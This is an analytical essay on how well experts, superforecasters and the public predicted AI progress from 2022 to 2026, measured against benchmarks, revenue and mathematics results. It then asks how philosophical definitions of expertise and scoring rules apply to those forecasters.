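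The organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. They split participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' beliefs about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants held no distinctive view on extinction, so a government would have learned little about that risk by consulting them. This is only weak evidence that short-run skill does not help with long-range forecasts, because 38 questions on such different subjects may not be enough to distinguish skill from luck.

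### Benchmarks since 2024

People who follow AI closely have forecast benchmark results more accurately, at least over one year. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the results with two partner organisations. Nearly three quarters of the respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives their median forecasts.

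| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

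These forecasts were good, given how far the scores moved. They were too high for SWE-Bench Verified and much too low for Cybench. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons for their Cybench forecasts and found that some had called the benchmark hard without extrapolating the trend in its scores, while others had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Forecasters who took o3 into account had a much smaller increase left to predict.

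Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, as the tournament's results on long-run risk might suggest. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. One may think that a machine with top scores is close to replacing workers, while the other thinks most of the difficulty is in work the benchmarks don't measure. Since both would forecast similar scores for next year, the accuracy of those forecasts can't show which of them is right.

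The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same group of people every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

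In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The score had already reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. The AI Digest respondents, who answered more than six months before the panel, had given a median of 40% for the end of 2025. The LEAP panel was more eminent and had more recent evidence, but its forecasts were less accurate.

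*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a survey from November and December 2025 that covered LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost seven percentage points. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would make the panel's forecast far too low even allowing for the small test set.

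The panel's most recent test concerns time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task that the best AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October thought this was on track.

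These results probably exaggerate how much the panel underestimated AI progress. A question about 2030 can be settled in 2026 only if AI reaches the level in question early, so the early results include the panel's underestimates but not any overestimates. The tournament's 2025 results and the AI Digest survey don't have this problem, because both asked about fixed dates that have passed. The medians also don't show how much the panellists disagreed. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030, so some panellists were much closer to the actual result than the median was.

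### Revenue, risk and everyday use

Forecasts of what AI would do outside the laboratory have gone wrong in more varied ways. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so they underestimated revenue even though they were more confident of rapid progress than almost anyone else.

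An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI that was several months old, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold. The next year's forecasts were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median for the leading companies was $225 billion, which may turn out too high.

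LEAP's question about AI at work shows how much a starting figure can matter. Todd says that most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the real share was 5.7%. The survey had told panellists that the share was 2% in November 2024, so they were predicting that it would double. The economists who produced the 2% figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the revised figures are comparable, the share grew by about 40%, so the panel underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth.

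The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve without human control) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Respondents doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of the median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. The survey also asked about a fourth rating, for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the forecasts could not be scored.

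The same respondents overestimated public alarm. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems as the most important open questions in the field, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

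Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey on when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% for December 2027 and calls his forecast "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

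Forecasts made only a few months ahead did no better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. They included forecasting systems, which by November equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. A similar question opened in October 2024 on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts (*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability ...*, 2024). The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The question's rules are stricter than LEAP's. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, so the question can stay open long after an AI solves a problem.

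One surprise can't show that these forecasters were badly calibrated, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and a median of 2054 leaves some probability for 2026. But the surprise is consistent with their other errors, and under logarithmic scoring the penalty for giving 5% to something that happens is 3.0, compared with 0.69 for giving it 50%.

Earlier forecasts on the same subject had scored very well. On Metaculus, 73 users answered a question from clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025?*, and their median was 1%. No AI did, so the forecast earned a nearly perfect score, though assuming that AI would never solve one would have scored slightly better. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a LEAP panellist whether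 this question was harder than others, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. He replied that it hadn't felt harder, but that its difficulty would depend on how accurate people's answers turned out to be.

AI's progress surprised mathematicians too. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, mocked what he saw as inflated predictions about AI, and the discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advance in mathematics. When he made the forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI claims, called it "pure fantasy".

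### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In October 2026 Todd compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. If the leaders promised something within six months, a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming it would take six to 18 months. Todd also rates *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts. For three of his own formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, while two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

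This is an informal review by one of the forecasters under review. Todd chose which predictions to compare, and most of what company leaders say comes without probabilities, so no scoring rule applies to it. A different selection makes the leaders look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the loudest public predictions, and by September 2026 it had graded five. The only success was that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. The failures were all too fast:

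- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site and Todd disagree less than it seems. The site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd counts it as a small error. Highly publicized predictions are also likely to be extreme, so a list of them will contain many failures even if the same people's less publicized predictions were sound. Neither source shows how well a typical company leader would do at assigning probabilities to a fixed set of questions.

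Whether superforecasters or AI experts are more accurate is less settled than Todd suggests. Experts did worse than forecasters in Steinhardt's comparison but better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions. On LEAP the two groups mostly agree, and where they differ, experts usually expect more progress. By the spring of 2026, however, superforecasters expected faster progress on some questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact by 2040 more than experts had, so they seem to have learned from their slower start.

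Superforecasters' trouble with AI is odd because forecasting works well on most subjects. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament on world politics, and Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that they stayed accurate on that subject for years. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the combined forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail there, but notes that some experts deny there is any problem to explain.

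Todd's account of his mistakes offers a partial explanation. AI progress sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends, but the new one continued, so his forecasts were too low. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps. When progress is steady, a low score tends to double over equal periods. If a score has gone from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time is more likely than one from 10% to 12%. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts had improved. But if progress slows, a forecaster who has learned to trust the faster trend will overestimate it.

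These results are all short-range. The tournament's resolved questions covered about three years at most, the AI Digest survey covered one year, and LEAP's first results arrived within months. The tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

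## Is the best of a poor field an expert?

In the 2022 tournament, domain experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but the results would still have surprised anyone who relied on the experts' forecasts. Whether such an advantage makes someone an expert depends on whether expertise requires more accuracy than other people have (the comparative condition), a fixed level of accuracy (the threshold condition), or both.

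### Goldman's three definitions

Goldman set out three versions of the truth-based definition in 2018:

- In the comparative version, an expert on a subject has more true beliefs about it, and fewer false ones, than most people do.
- In the mixed version, an expert must also have a very substantial number of true beliefs about it, however many other people have.
- In the absolute version, anyone who has enough true beliefs and avoids enough errors is an expert, even if most people do just as well.

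He added the second condition because of a case in which an astronomer discovers a planet in a distant galaxy and has only three beliefs about it, all true. Nobody else knows that the planet exists, so she knows far more about it than anyone else, but it seems odd to call her an expert on it.

Another of Goldman's cases supports a comparative definition. The best physician of the eighth century had many more false medical beliefs than an average physician has today, but was plausibly a medical expert for the time. Goldman thinks speakers choose a comparison class to suit the conversation, here other eighth-century physicians. The absolute definition fits native speakers of English, who may nearly all be experts on English, though few know it much better than the rest. Grundmann disagrees because he thinks "expert" partly means being superior to laypeople, so not everyone can be an expert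 at the same task. He cites Elizabeth Fricker and David Coady, two philosophers who write about testimony, for the same condition.

AI forecasters can meet the comparative version fairly easily, since most people have thought little about the subject. The mixed version excludes someone known for a single success. Eric Schmidt was right about AI and mathematics, but one correct forecast, like three true beliefs about a planet, is too little to qualify. On the absolute version, there may be no experts on the future of AI, even if some forecasters are much better than others.

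The requirement to have fewer false beliefs causes a separate problem. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, compares oncologists testing a new cancer treatment with a herbalist who suspends judgement about all such experiments. The oncologists will probably form some false beliefs about the treatment and the herbalist will form none, but a patient should still ask the oncologists.

Forecasters can't gain this advantage by staying silent if everyone has to answer the same questions, but they can come close by always answering 50%. That strategy would have narrowly beaten the AI Digest respondents on OpenAI's risk ratings. Under a purely comparative test, someone who has expressed no opinion can therefore qualify as an expert if most other people are bad enough.

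### More accurate, or accurate enough?

According to Alexandra's (2014) review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Coady defines an expert as someone with a significantly greater store of accurate information about a subject than most people. He rejects an absolute threshold, writing in a passage that Croce quotes that such people are experts "whether or not they are well-informed from a God's-eye point of view". His reason is that experts are people laypeople can go to for accurate answers, and someone who knows more than the laypeople can fill that role.

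Croce supports this reasoning with the case of Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer. Emma reads an introductory medical textbook and begins to question the healer's opinions. She knows far too little medicine to pass an absolute test, but she can give the others true information they lack. If the purpose of experts is to help laypeople learn, Emma seems to qualify. Croce rejects that premise because he thinks experts are people who can advance their field.

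Emma has few beliefs, but they come from a decent textbook and are probably accurate. Goldman describes a different case, in which most people hold many false beliefs about a subject and Jones has avoided a few of the common errors. Emma's neighbours can sensibly take her word on the questions she can answer, but people who take Jones's word will mostly end up with false beliefs. Emma's case is therefore a good reason to stop requiring experts to know many truths, but not to stop requiring them to be accurate. Bad forecasters of AI are usually more like Jones, because they have an opinion on every question.

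Grundmann makes a similar point about reliability. Without a threshold, the most competent person in a very incompetent population could count as an expert while being wrong more often than right. Suppose most people answer 30% of some yes-or-no questions correctly and one person answers 40% correctly. A listener who knew this would do better to believe the opposite of what that person said.

Fileva objects that anyone who has taken a college chemistry course probably knows more chemistry than most people, but few such students are experts. One remedy is to require a very high rank, such as the 99.99th percentile. That would leave about 800,000 of the world's eight billion people, which is probably more than have ever made a careful forecast about AI. A stricter percentile also doesn't help if the whole field is poor. The Greek philosopher Democritus, who thought that everything is made of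 atoms, may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries. Fileva denies that this would make him an expert on what matter is made of.

This seems to conflict with Goldman's verdict on the eighth-century physician, who was also the best in a poor field. One difference is that the physician could see which patients recovered, while Democritus had no way to check his views about atoms. In a similar pair of cases, Grundmann counts the astronomer Ptolemy as an expert in his own time, even though Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. He doesn't count the phrenologist Gall as an expert at any time. Ptolemy's methods predicted, at least roughly, where planets would appear, while Gall's never worked. People who forecast benchmark scores are like the physician, because they get results within a year or two. When they forecast the arrival of general intelligence,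 they are closer to Democritus, because even the person with the best opinion has had little chance to correct it.

Requiring experts to meet a threshold of true belief may seem to exclude too many people. Ferreira Filho's *Outlines for a Metatheory of Expertise from the Veritistic Approach* discusses Watson's objection that Newton would fail such a test if today's physics is correct, and that today's physicists may fail it too if later physicists find them wrong. This is much less of a problem if we score predictions rather than theories. Newton's laws still predict the positions of most planets very accurately. Similarly, a forecaster who is mistaken about why AI improves can still give good probabilities.

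Comparison with a poor majority can also favour people whose methods are worse. In one of Grundmann's cases, most people are sceptical about a subject and Ben believes whatever he hears about it. Ben ends up with more true beliefs than the sceptics, who reject truths along with falsehoods, but he is less competent than they are.

Something like this could easily have happened with AI. Company leaders came out well in Todd's comparison, so someone who believed every company's announcements might have beaten most superforecasters over the 18 months it covered without being able to tell good announcements from bad ones. If progress slowed, the same habit would put them near the bottom. A fixed accuracy threshold would not exclude them either if they were lucky enough during the scoring period, so the test also has to cover periods when optimism was a mistake.

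### Compared with whom?

"Most people" could mean the public, other specialists or everyone who has ever lived. A typical participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was far more accurate than the public, about as accurate as other specialists and no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

Comparing specialists with the public helps a layperson judge whether a specialist is likely to know better than they do. It is less helpful to a government choosing between specialists, because all of them would pass. But if an expert has to be more accurate than most other specialists, about half of the field will fail and somebody will pass, however good or bad the field is.

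Newcomers can also change a forecaster's rank without changing the forecaster's accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a test on which forecasting systems and people answer the same kinds of questions. On the test's preliminary ranking, which uses questions generated from datasets, 17 entries from forecasting systems now rank above the superforecasters, whereas only one did until very recently.

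Whether forecasters look like experts also depends on which forecasting systems they are compared with. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports a contest on Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and 274 systems. The professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. They beat a team of all 274 systems by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals individually finished above every system. The professionals look like clear experts next to a typical system and roughly equal to the best ones.

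Goldman's definitions refer to people, so one could exclude forecasting systems and simple rules from the comparison class. A superforecaster might then still count as an expert, but that wouldn't help anyone decide whose forecast to use. Someone who needs an accurate probability should compare the forecaster with every other source they could reasonably consult.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.22 on a set of questions about AI, and their peers average 0.24. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and a rule that extrapolates the trend scores 0.18. Suppose also that these scores reflect lasting differences in accuracy, since a gap of 0.02 on a few questions could easily be luck.

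The forecaster is more accurate than the average peer, and so meets the comparative condition if most peers score close to that average. The mixed and absolute versions need a threshold, which could be beating a constant forecast of 50% or beating the trend rule. The forecaster meets the first but not the second, so people who agree on every score could still disagree about whether the forecaster is an expert.

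Doing better than always answering 50% is a weak test. The forecaster's penalty is only 12% lower than the penalty for always answering 50%, while the peers' is 4% lower and the trend rule's is 28% lower. The test is even weaker when most of the events are unlikely. If only 10% of them happen, answering 10% every time scores 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.22 would be doing badly while still beating 50%.

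The trend rule is a better test for many questions about AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), extrapolation has worked reasonably well for related subjects, such as the long growth in the power of computer chips, and several independent trends can be checked against one another. But extrapolation assumes that trends will continue, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

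Using such a rule also takes some judgement. The best scores on the MMLU benchmark rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, and a straight line through those two points passes 100% by 2026, which is impossible. The length of software task that AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and, judging by recent data, the pace may have increased. Starting from one hour, the length would reach 16 hours after 28 months if it doubled every seven months, but 128 hours if it doubled every four. Evaluators therefore have to specify the rule before they know the outcomes, or they can choose a trend that makes the forecaster look good or bad.

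A third possible threshold is being accurate enough to change a decision. Suppose there are 200 possible events, half of which happen, and each one that happens causes a loss of 100 unless a government has bought a precaution against it. The forecaster gives half of the events a 67% chance and the other half a 33% chance, and is perfectly calibrated, which gives a Brier score of 0.22. Calibrated peers who say 60% and 40% score 0.24, and a calibrated trend rule that gives 76% and 24% scores 0.18. The government buys the precaution whenever the expected loss is greater than its price. The table shows the government's total costs at four prices.

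| Source of advice | Brier score | Price 10 | Price 30 | Price 35 | Price 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| Peers | 0.24 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,500 |
| Forecaster | 0.22 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,800 | 7,800 |
| Trend rule | 0.18 | 2,000 | 5,400 | 5,900 | 6,900 |

At a price of 10, the government buys every precaution whichever advice it takes, so none of the advice is useful. At 30, only the trend rule changes what the government does. At 35, the forecaster's advice becomes useful but the peers' advice does not, and at 45 all three are useful. Whether the forecaster passes this test therefore depends on the price of the precaution, which has nothing to do with the forecaster.

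A fixed Brier score can't replace the test either, because two forecasters with the same score can be worth very different amounts to the same government. Another forecaster could also score 0.22 by always saying 100% or 0% and being right 78% of the time. A government that followed this forecaster would pay 3,200 at a price of 10, much more than if it had ignored everyone, because it would be unprotected against 22 losses. At a price of 35 it would pay 5,700, less than if it had followed the trend rule.

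### When to defer

Alexandra objects to Coady's definition because people usually treat experts as authorities as well as informants. An authority's opinion replaces the reasons a layperson would otherwise have acted on. If people defer in this way to anyone who meets the comparative condition, they will sometimes defer to Jones.

A person can give someone else's opinion more weight than their own without treating the other person as an authority. A listener whose own forecasts would score 0.30 would do better to adopt those of the forecaster who scores 0.22, and better still to use the trend rule, which beats that forecaster. The best available judge's view deserves more weight than one's own whenever the judge is likely to be more accurate on that kind of question, but it deserves complete deference only if no other source would be more accurate or add useful information.

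A forecaster who scores worse than a rule may still improve on it when their forecasts are averaged. The Brier score of the average of two forecasts equals the average of their two scores, minus a quarter of the average squared difference between them. In the example, the average of the two scores is 0.20. If the forecaster and the trend rule typically differ by more than about 28 percentage points, averaging them will produce a score below 0.18, which is better than either alone. If they nearly always agree, the listener should use the rule alone.

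A rule is most useful when a quantity has followed a steady trend and nobody has specific evidence that the trend is about to end. If a government has just banned the sale of the chips that AI companies need, a forecaster who takes the ban into account may be a better guide than a rule that ignores it. Some questions, such as whether humans will go extinct, have no trend to extend, so a listener may have nothing to consult except people's judgement.

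Answering 50% is not always a neutral way to suspend judgement, even when the available judges do worse than a constant 50% on similar questions. A 50% chance that AI will kill everyone next year would justify drastic measures, and someone who has no idea when general intelligence will arrive can't give 50% each to the 2020s, the 2030s and the 2040s. A person with no good source can instead accept a wide range of probabilities and look for a choice that does tolerably well across it. Waiting for better evidence is also a choice, since a government that waits forgoes precautions in the meantime.

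Listeners sometimes have evidence that the best judges lacked. Anyone who read METR's result for Mythos while the LEAP survey on time horizons was still open had evidence that panellists who answered earlier did not. That reader had good reason to expect a longer time horizon than the panel's median forecast, even if the panellists were much better forecasters in general.

### Both conditions, or a matter of degree?

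On Grundmann's account of deference, a layperson has a reason to believe what an expert says if the expert is sufficiently competent. If the expert has more evidence than the layperson and reasons from it better, the layperson also has a reason to set aside their own thoughts, because using them would probably lead away from the truth. Jones provides only the second reason, while someone who is accurate but no more accurate than the layperson provides only the first. The kind of authority Alexandra describes requires both conditions on this account.

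Any exact threshold will separate people with nearly the same score. If an expert must score below 0.18, then someone at 0.179 is an expert and someone at 0.181 is not, although hardly any decision would depend on the difference. Goldman accepts that expertise comes in degrees and that the threshold is very vague. A listener who knows the scores of a forecaster and the alternatives learns nothing more from being told whether the forecaster is an expert.

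However, most listeners don't know forecasters' scores, and a committee that invites an "expert" to advise it will probably assume that the person is reliable. That is a good reason to keep both conditions for the title and to call the leader of a poor field something more modest, such as "the best available forecaster". For questions about AI that have a clear trend, being more accurate than an extrapolation of the trend seems a reasonable minimum, since nobody should defer to a person who is less accurate than a rule they could apply themselves.

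If a question has no trend and the only rule available is to say 50%, a forecaster could count as an expert under this standard by scoring 0.24. It would then be easiest to become an expert on the subjects people know least about. A threshold based on decisions avoids this problem, because someone who barely improves on 50% will seldom give a government reason to act differently.

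## Which questions should count, and how much?

Whether a forecaster passes as an expert depends on which questions are scored, whatever the threshold. A forecaster could pass by answering only easy questions, or by being right about things nobody needs to know. Definitions that count true and false beliefs have the same problem, because they treat every belief alike.

### Why counting truths fails

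Someone who believes that their dog is in the garden presumably also believes that it isn't in the house or in Siberia. It is hard to say whether they hold one belief or three. *The Measure of Knowledge* (Treanor, 2013) takes this example from the philosopher Michael Williams and argues that counting would fail even if we agreed on what a single belief is. If there are infinitely many truths and a person can learn only finitely many, the number they don't know is always infinite, so a simple count would make adults exactly as ignorant as they were at the age of ten.

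Sentences are no better as a unit, because "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter", but each is one sentence. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, compares counting sentences to measuring how much whisky is in a bottle by the number of swigs it takes to empty it.

Forecasting questions are already written down and numbered, which makes them easy to count, but an organiser can easily turn one question into ten by asking whether the best score on a benchmark will pass 50%, 55%, 60% and so on. A forecaster who is right about that benchmark then gets credit ten times for one insight. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) complain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that questions generated from recurring data, such as economic indicators, tend to be highly correlated or relatively trivial.

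Trivial truths can also pad a total. Treanor imagines one man who learns everything in a 30-volume encyclopedia and another who spends his life in a windowless room, repeatedly pulling out a tape measure and memorising the reading. The second man works fast enough to learn as many truths as the first, but the first obviously knows far more. Easy questions can improve an average in the same way. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.25 on ten serious questions can add 90 questions like "Will the Moon still be there next week?", answer 99% to each, and bring the average down to about 0.025.

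People can also avoid error by having no opinions, as Croce's herbalist does. In a note to his 2018 definitions, Goldman suggested that experts might therefore need only a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. In another note, he agreed that the propositions we count should be important for understanding the subject, but he knew of no easy way to define importance.

Measuring reliability as the proportion of beliefs that are true doesn't remove the need to weigh questions by importance. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, describes a factory where exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. One inspector plays video games and stamps every widget "OK" without looking, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. His colleague tests each widget carefully with a detector, but she occasionally slips and is wrong three times in 1,000, which gives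 her a lower truth ratio than his. Adler thinks that only the careful inspector can know that a widget is sound, and concludes that knowledge and justification must involve more than a high proportion of true beliefs.

The ratio also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the two inspectors make. In a million widgets, the careless inspector makes 1,000 mistakes, all of which send a defective widget to a customer. The careful inspector makes 3,000, but if she is equally likely to misjudge good and defective widgets, only three of her mistakes send out a defective one. The other 2,997 are good widgets she rejects. She is the better inspector if a missed defect costs more than about three times as much as a wasted widget.

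Adler adds a third inspector, who uses the detector and also allows for how rare defects are. When the detector reads "OK", this inspector can be 99.9997% sure that the widget is sound. When it reads "defect", the chance of a defect is only about 25%, since most such readings are false alarms. If the other two inspectors are certain of their verdicts, the Brier scores are about 0.00075 for the third inspector, 0.001 for the careless one and 0.003 for the careful one. The Brier score puts the best method first, but it still ranks the careless inspector, who never looks, above the careful one, who tests every widget. Similarly, someone who says every year that AI will cause no disaster will score very well until one happens.

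### Answers to questions of interest

Goldman's earlier proposal, from 1999, is more promising, and Olsson (2011) sets it out in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*. On this proposal, a belief has value only as an answer to a question that interests the person who holds it. In the simplest version, believing the true answer is worth 1, withholding judgement is worth 0.5 and rejecting the true answer is worth 0. In the main version, the value is the person's credence in the true answer. If Mary wonders whether it will rain tomorrow, gives rain an 80% chance, and it rains, her credence is worth 0.8.

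This deals with several of the problems at once. Tape-measure readings earn no credit if nobody is interested in them, and people who stay silent about a question that does interest them get only half marks. The scoring rule rewards exaggeration, as the unsquared gap does, but it can be replaced with the Brier score without changing the rest. We still have to decide whose interests should determine the questions.

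The layperson who wants the answer is the obvious candidate to decide which questions count, and how much. Goldman, quoted in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values* (Grimm 2008), says that our interest in information comes from curiosity and practical concerns. Grimm argues that curiosity is selective too. Someone who declines to spend an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, doesn't seem to have missed anything, even intellectually. *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology* (Fallis 2006) proposes weighting true beliefs by how much the topic interests us.

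The objection that such a weighting no longer measures purely epistemic value (value from the standpoint of knowledge alone) matters little to someone choosing an adviser. A bigger problem is that people's interests differ. A forecaster who is good on jobs and bad on weapons would be an expert for a trade union but not for a defence ministry, even though the forecaster's knowledge is the same in both cases. Laypeople may also not know what to ask. In 2019, few would have asked how quickly language models would improve.

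The subject itself could instead determine which questions are important. Goldman's primary questions are the ones that chiefly interest researchers in the subject, but researchers may prefer questions they can measure or publish on. Treanor wants a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and proposes that a person knows more the more closely their picture of the world resembles the world. Learning that electrons exist improves the resemblance much more than learning that a shirt has an even number of threads. Treanor admits that philosophers don't understand this kind of similarity well, and it would be hard to use for scoring. It isn't clear whether a forecast of AI's effect on wages or one of its skill at mathematics would do more to bring someone's picture closer to the future as a whole.

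Pritchard's *Intellectual Virtues and the Epistemic Value of Truth* takes a related approach, defending truth as the fundamental epistemic good by treating virtuous inquiry as the more basic idea. We might then count the questions that a virtuous inquirer would pursue. This would exclude questions about phone book entries, but a virtuous economist and a virtuous engineer will still pursue different questions about AI.

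The last option is to weight questions by their stakes. This makes sense in the widget factory, where mistakes can be weighted by their cost, and a government could weight forecasts in the same way. For AI, however, a few questions would dominate the total. If a question about extinction has a weight of 1,000 and 50 questions about nearer matters have a weight of one each, the 50 questions, which are the ones that will resolve, make up less than 5% of the total. People also disagree about the stakes because they disagree about the forecasts. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible will see no reason to give it any weight, so the parties would have to settle who is right about catastrophe before they could agree on a test.

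For choosing an adviser, the listener's needs, including the stakes, seem the best guide to how much each question should count. Evaluators don't have to know those needs in advance if they publish a separate score for each subject. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.10 on benchmarks and 0.30 on employment, and another scores 0.20 on both. With equal weights they tie. For a listener who cares three times as much about employment, the weighted averages are 0.25 for the first and 0.20 for the second. For one who cares three times as much about benchmarks, they are 0.15 and 0.20. A single published average of 0.20 for each forecaster would hide these differences.

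### Easy and hard questions

Even if everyone agreed on how important each question is, raw scores would mislead when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose X answers only easy questions and scores 0.02, which is also the typical score on those questions. Y answers only hard ones and scores 0.18, where the typical score is 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. X's raw score is nine times better, but X has only matched the typical forecaster, while Y has done much better.

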